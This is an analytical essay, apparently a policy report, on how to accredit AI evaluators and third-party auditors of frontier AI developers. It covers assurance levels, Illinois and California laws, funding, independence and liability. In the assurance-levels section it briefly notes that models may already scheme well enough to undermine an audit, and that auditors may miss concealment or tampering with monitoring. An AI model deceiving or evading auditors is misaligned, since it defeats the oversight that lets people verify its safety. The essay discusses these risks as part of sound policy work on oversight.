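The strongest reason for the British government's caution is that evaluators' standards are hard to compare. Brown also describes the field as "the Wild West", with no firm standards for how much testing is enough. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she has to help every client define what a good result would be. An accreditation body could check that such work is careful and well documented, but it could not easily tell whether two evaluators had applied equally demanding criteria.

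### Weak methods and small firms

The roadmap warns that certifying assurance processes too early could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and make it harder for firms to update their methods. The government also expects the cost and delay to keep out smaller firms, as happened with the Common Criteria. It raises these objections to process certification, but they could apply to accreditation as well. Assessors find it easier to check whether a firm followed a published method than whether a new method is better, so firms may stay with the old one.

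However, New York made a weak method mandatory without any accreditation. The city's rule requires auditors to calculate a ratio comparing how often different groups score above the median, and better auditors could only add other measures, not replace that ratio. Accreditation would probably do less to freeze methods if assessors examined how each firm chooses and validates its methods instead of requiring everybody to use the same one, though the assessors would need to understand the methods well.

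The cost of an assessment is a concern because it takes up a larger share of a small firm's income. But a market without accreditation can also favour established firms. Fathom describes how a very large company looking for an AI evaluator calls one of a few well-known firms. In New York, where anyone independent could be an auditor, three firms produced 56% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found. A competent newcomer might gain more from having an accreditation to show clients than it lost in fees.

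Accreditation could therefore begin with narrow, clearly defined tasks while the British consortium works on skills and ethics. Calculating New York's impact ratios is a good candidate. Assessors could give every firm seeking accreditation the same hiring records, with race missing from some entries and one group too small to yield reliable results, and check whether the firms reported the same ratios and the same doubts about the data. A small firm could take such a test cheaply, and passing it would not commit anyone to the four-fifths rule or to the median.

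## Independent audits of frontier AI developers

Auditing a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, requires access to software and documents that the company guards closely, whereas New York's bias auditors needed only hiring records and a formula. Only a few companies build such models, and few people outside them know how to assess one. An auditor could easily come to depend on its clients for both income and access. Illinois will nevertheless require yearly audits from 2028, and its law does not make anyone responsible for approving the auditors.

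### Evaluators who work by invitation

Several organisations already test models before release. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies. Private evaluators include METR; Apollo Research, which focuses on deception by models; and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal with 48 contributors, estimates that such organisations together have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo 15 to 20, while the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

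Governments pay for their own institutes. The private evaluators generally live on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers.

The developer decides what an evaluator may see, regardless of who pays for the evaluation. Evaluators usually send questions to the model through an online interface for a few weeks at most, and sometimes for only a few days. They rarely see training data or the model's internal workings. Developers often decline to promise that they won't train on the test questions. Some also change the model during the test, or substitute a weaker version when their computers are overloaded, without telling the evaluator.

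The developer also has a large say in what the evaluator may publish, because the two sides negotiate a contract each time. These contracts are confidential, though OpenAI has published excerpts from its own. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without naming the testers, so readers cannot ask them whether they agree with its account. In a more useful arrangement, METR read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

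In December 2025, METR, the research organisation RAND and six others founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer may soften a criticism for fear of losing access to the next model. Paying evaluators from a central pool like the one in Gujarat would not remove that fear unless they also had a right of access.

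### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much an audit can establish. The table gives its cost estimates, which the paper describes as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What a reader could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Questions to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; some private documents | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only more skilled testing would reveal; any deliberate concealment |
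| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's internal workings, test logs, incident records, interviews with staff | The company's own tests give the reported results, and it followed its release procedure | Faults in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The whole model, its training data, all relevant staff and records, continuous monitoring | The company has hidden no training run above an agreed size | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring |
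| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Surprise inspections, checks of the computer hardware, several independent audit teams | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even if it tried to evade them | Completely new methods of evasion |

If a developer claims that it has no model more dangerous than the one it sells, an auditor at level 1 has to take the developer's word. At level 2, the auditor can confirm that customers receive the same model that the auditor tested, but the developer could still be using a stronger one internally.

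At level 3, the auditor would also track the developer's computing power. If the developer's machines could have done 100 units of training in a year and the records account for 97, a secret training run could have used at most three. How reassuring that is depends on what someone could do with three units and whether the auditor has found all the machines.

Levels 1 and 2 can catch mistakes and sloppy work but are much less likely to catch fraud. PIP's auditors had the same weakness. The proposal recommends level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, its contributors considered level 1 achievable immediately and expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-year. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

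They also expected at least a few months to pass before models could scheme well enough to undermine an audit. Models may already be able to do this, which would make a level 1 result less reassuring than it appears in the table, because that result is based mostly on the model's answers.

The levels are still a useful idea because they would stop developers from presenting three weeks of testing as an examination of the whole company. But nobody has tested whether two auditors working at the same level would reach the same conclusion. A number from one to four could also look more precise than it is, as the Common Criteria levels did.

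### Accreditation for specialists

No single expert is likely to understand biological weapons, computer security and a company's management equally well. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes a tiered accreditation programme in its Recommendation 3. All auditors would first qualify in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then earn endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity, information security or alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended). The programme could also accredit firms based on their qualified staff and quality management.

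A lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole report and bring in specialists from other organisations. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, so academics could contribute without first becoming professional auditors. The contributors consider the pool of talent in universities too large to ignore.

Like sub-scopes for accreditation bodies, the endorsements would help a developer's customers notice if, for example, nobody on the audit team knew biology. But somebody has to set and mark the biosecurity examination, and in such a small field the examiners may be the candidates' colleagues. Some of the proposal's contributors also work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that could gain from a larger market for audits.

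### What Illinois will require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit rule to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. From 2028, each company must publish a framework for managing these risks, follow it, and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

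The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm that hires a few specialists could probably qualify. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment terms may not depend on the audit's result.

The law does not require the auditor to hold a licence or accreditation, so the developer initially decides whether its auditor is qualified. The attorney general could presumably argue in court that an unqualified auditor's report does not meet the audit requirement. The developer would then risk a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law provides no penalty for the auditor.

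Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has no generally accepted criteria yet. In practice, auditors will mostly compare the company's conduct with its own framework. The law lists ten subjects the framework must cover but sets no maximum level of risk.

A company might promise to have biologists test each new model and to have a committee consider their report. If the biologists find a serious danger and the committee records its reasons for releasing the model anyway, the company may well have kept its promise. If it had promised never to release a model with that danger, it would have broken the law. Companies therefore have a reason to write vague frameworks, although auditors can counter this a little because they must also assess each company's internal controls in detail.

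The rules on access are stronger. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. It's less clear whether "materials" includes the model itself, which the auditor would need in order to repeat the company's tests.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must describe the methods, the people involved and their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. State officials can ask for a copy, which apparently can also be redacted. Unlike the PCAOB's inspectors, they have no express right to the auditor's working papers.

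When the bill passed, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* noted that the 2028 start left about a year and a half to build auditing expertise. Just over a year now remains.

### Europe, California and New York

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides for outside evaluation of models, whereas Illinois law provides for an audit of compliance. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers that sign the code must have independent external evaluations, including after a model's release, to the extent that they can find qualified evaluators. A shortage of evaluators could excuse a developer from this requirement. A public list of accredited evaluators would make that excuse harder to use, since the developer would have to explain why nobody on the list was suitable.

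Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers an easier way to show they comply with the AI Act. Many had signed by January 2026, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

California and New York also regulate frontier developers, but neither requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit requirement the Illinois law's most significant departure from California's and New York's laws.

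An earlier version of California's 2025 frontier AI law included a yearly audit, but the requirement was dropped, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Audit requirements were also dropped from several other California AI bills. Business groups opposing AB 1405, a separate bill to register AI auditors, complained that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no settled procedures or rules of conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a system for deciding who may audit and by what standards.

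### Three ways to check the auditors

One option is to use existing accreditation bodies such as ANAB and UKAS. They already know how to watch assessors at work, handle complaints and suspend a firm, and they could begin without a new law. ISO/IEC 17029, the standard for bodies that verify claims, seems a natural starting point because a frontier audit largely checks what a developer says about itself. The California Chamber of Commerce makes a related case for established standards organisations, arguing that they can bring together thousands of experts over many years, while the seven-member state commission in an earlier version of SB 813 could not have covered every field.

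Confidentiality makes it difficult to accredit auditors of frontier AI developers. The accreditation body's assessors would have to enter the same secure room as the auditors to witness an audit, and peer evaluators might have to join them. A developer that forbids its auditors to take notes is unlikely to welcome two more teams. Accreditation bodies could instead give every applicant the same practice audit, using a freely available model and company records with deliberate faults. This would test an auditor's skill but reveal little about how the auditor treats a paying client.

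*Frontier AI Auditing* favors a public inspector modelled on the PCAOB. The inspector would be a non-profit whose standards need government approval. It could pay staff more than the civil service does, inspect audits, fine auditors and revoke their accreditation. It might also have a different auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Unlike the PCAOB, it could probably examine every audit, because there would be so few.

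An inspector who can repeat an audit could also have done the original. The British institute already has more technical staff than METR and Apollo combined, so governments can evidently hire some of the right people. The contributors respond that relying entirely on governments would be risky because they may lack the expertise, capacity and speed. Several private auditors would also use different methods, and one might notice what another missed. These seem fair reasons to have private auditors as well as a government institute, but weak reasons to keep the institute out of auditing.

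The third option is state licensing of private verifiers. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, summarises it in an announcement by Fathom, which sponsored SB 813. The government sets the safety outcomes, licensed experts verify whether a company achieves them, and companies take part voluntarily because verification benefits them. Verifiers would compete to find better methods, and the government could change a licence condition faster than a legislature can rewrite a law.

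California's governor signed SB 813 in September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish by 2028 criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending or removing them. Applicants must show their qualifications and propose their own tests and measures. At the same time, the governor signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors, according to the trade news site CIO Dive. Developers do not have to hire the verification organizations or the registered auditors.

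The final law contains only part of Hadfield's model. Under an earlier version, a commission would have written safety standards, including criteria for whether a system's risk was appropriate to its purpose. The final law requires the agency to set criteria for the verifiers but does not require a limit on the risk from the systems they assess. Two licensed verifiers could therefore use different tests and thresholds, and a developer could choose between them.

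Other American lawmakers are considering the same approach. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would have made large developers hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year. Its sponsors have since introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom supports as a way to create a competitive market of verifiers. Connecticut has authorised a pilot, and Virginia's *Chapter 426* orders a study of whether licensing is feasible.

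The table compares how the three designs would probably perform.

| Test | Existing accreditation bodies | Public inspector | State-licensed verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Audit firms pay for their accreditation | A compulsory levy could pay for inspections | Developers pay verifiers; the state has to fund the licensing |
| Competence | Assessors know auditing, but few know frontier models | Higher salaries could attract specialists | Depends on the agency's staff and outside advisers |
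| Capture | Audit firms may look for a lenient accreditation body | Politicians or the industry may influence the board | Verifiers may compete by being lenient |
| Liability | Accreditation does not settle who pays for harm | The inspector can punish auditors even if nobody sues | A licence can carry legal protection, with conditions |
| Recognition abroad | A worldwide arrangement exists but would need extending | Governments would have to make agreements | Each state or country would have to accept the licence |

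### Too few clients for independence

Accountants often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their income. A firm with equally large clients would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and at least eleven to keep each below 10%. There may not be eleven frontier developers willing to hire the same firm. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that AI auditors may need a higher limit or could take on other kinds of work. That work could not include advising the companies they audit.

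A levy on developers would reduce this dependence, and the amounts are small. A $1 million audit costs 0.2% of the yearly revenue at which the Illinois law begins to apply. Anthropic, itself a developer, proposed in June 2026 that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding. It also proposed that evaluators generally be free to publish their concerns, as long as they left out confidential information. A developer could support both ideas and still resist a particular auditor, so the pool would work best if someone other than the developers assigned the auditors.

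SB 813, by contrast, lets a verifier accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, provided that the fees don't depend on the result. This condition rules out direct payment for a favorable result, but it does little about the verifier's hope of being hired again, which is probably the stronger influence in a market with so few clients.

Auditors' shareholdings are another difficulty, because many people who understand frontier models own part of a company that builds them. *Frontier AI Auditing* would ban lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, but would let other team members do so if they disclose it. The Illinois ban applies to the auditing organisation, while its staff apparently need only have their conflicts listed in the report. Excluding every shareholder might leave too few qualified people, but a specialist with a lot of money at stake shouldn't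 be the only person on the team able to judge the most important test.

Public authorities can lose their independence too. The Federal Aviation Administration, whose work Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI regulation to resemble, let Boeing itself certify 96% of the 737 MAX's parts before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency reported undue pressure from management. A public AI inspector that had to borrow its experts from developers could lose its independence in a similar way.

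### Who pays when an audit is wrong?

If a model passes an audit and later causes serious harm, it is unclear whether victims could recover money from the auditor. Fathom describes the question as almost entirely unresolved and argues that open-ended liability keeps evaluators out of the field. Shea Brown of BABL AI would like insurance designed for the profession.

An auditor could not cover the largest losses. Illinois counts property damage above $1 billion from a single incident as catastrophic, and $1 billion is more than 1,600 times the highest estimated fee for a level 1 audit. A developer might also sue over an unfavourable report that lowered its share price. Auditors could respond to these risks by refusing to audit the most dangerous systems, even though those systems most need audits.

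*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. It also warns against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable. Protecting auditors from lawsuits by the developer seems easier to justify than protecting them from lawsuits by victims, because protection from the developer encourages honest criticism. Neither protection should cover an auditor who invented results.

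Protection for the developer is a separate matter, and California's lawmakers changed their minds about it. Suppose a user sues over harm from a certified model:

- In April 2025, SB 813 would have given the developer immunity, according to California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), so the claim would have failed.
- A later version, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises, would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. The user could still have won by proving otherwise.
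- Under the final law, a court may consider an audit that followed a recognised standard, but the audit does not decide the case.

Immunity would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and an equally strong reason to choose the most lenient certifier. The final rule largely avoids that danger, but it offers developers little in return for a voluntary audit. The new verifiers may therefore have few customers unless insurers or large buyers ask for their reports.

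The Illinois law gives victims no new right to sue but leaves their existing rights in place, so an injured person could still try an ordinary negligence claim against an auditor. As the PIP cases showed, courts can take many years to decide whether a certifier owed a duty to people who had never hired it.

### Audits across borders

A developer with customers in Illinois and Europe would like one audit to satisfy the rules in both places. The Illinois law allows a company to comply through equivalent federal rules, if the state designates any, but has no similar provision for foreign rules. One auditor could still prepare one set of evidence and write separate reports. California's agency must, where practicable, align its criteria with existing audit standards and accept reports made for similar requirements.

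Existing accreditation bodies can build on the Global ACI arrangement, which already covers validation and verification. But its signatories have made no agreement about frontier AI, and accreditation does not override a country's controls on sensitive technology. American export rules may stop foreign auditors from seeing some information, and Chinese law restricts sending certain data abroad. *Frontier AI Auditing* found no known case in which outsiders tested a Chinese model before its release.

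The proposal suggests letting several governments appoint members of a public inspector's board, which could make the inspector's decisions more acceptable abroad, especially among allies. China and the United States would probably want their own inspectors involved in any agreement between them, which is one reason the proposal includes a fourth level of assurance.

### A certificate before the criteria

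A serious objection to all three designs is that accrediting auditors could make an arbitrary judgement look official if nobody agrees on how safe a frontier model should be. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the 2025 bill's voluntary approach but warned lawmakers against creating premature expectations about the rules and who should certify compliance. Investors already tend to believe that a financial audit rules out fraud, though auditors promise much less. The public will probably make the same mistake when it sees "independently verified" beside an AI model's name.

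Supporters of early audits can reply that auditors can answer many useful questions without a definition of "safe". An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it reported, whether it left out the worst results, and whether it released the model it tested. Waiting for agreed criteria would leave the public relying on the company's own answers. Audits could also help produce the criteria, since auditors would learn which tests reveal problems and which every model passes.

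The reply holds for narrow statements of fact but not for a general certificate of safety. With current knowledge, an auditor could report that the company's biological tests gave the stated results for one version of a model. The report should lapse when the company changes the model or its safeguards enough to affect those results. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends such conditions, and would have the auditor confirm that any public summary is fair. Illinois leaves the summary to the developer, which has an incentive to choose the most reassuring sentences.
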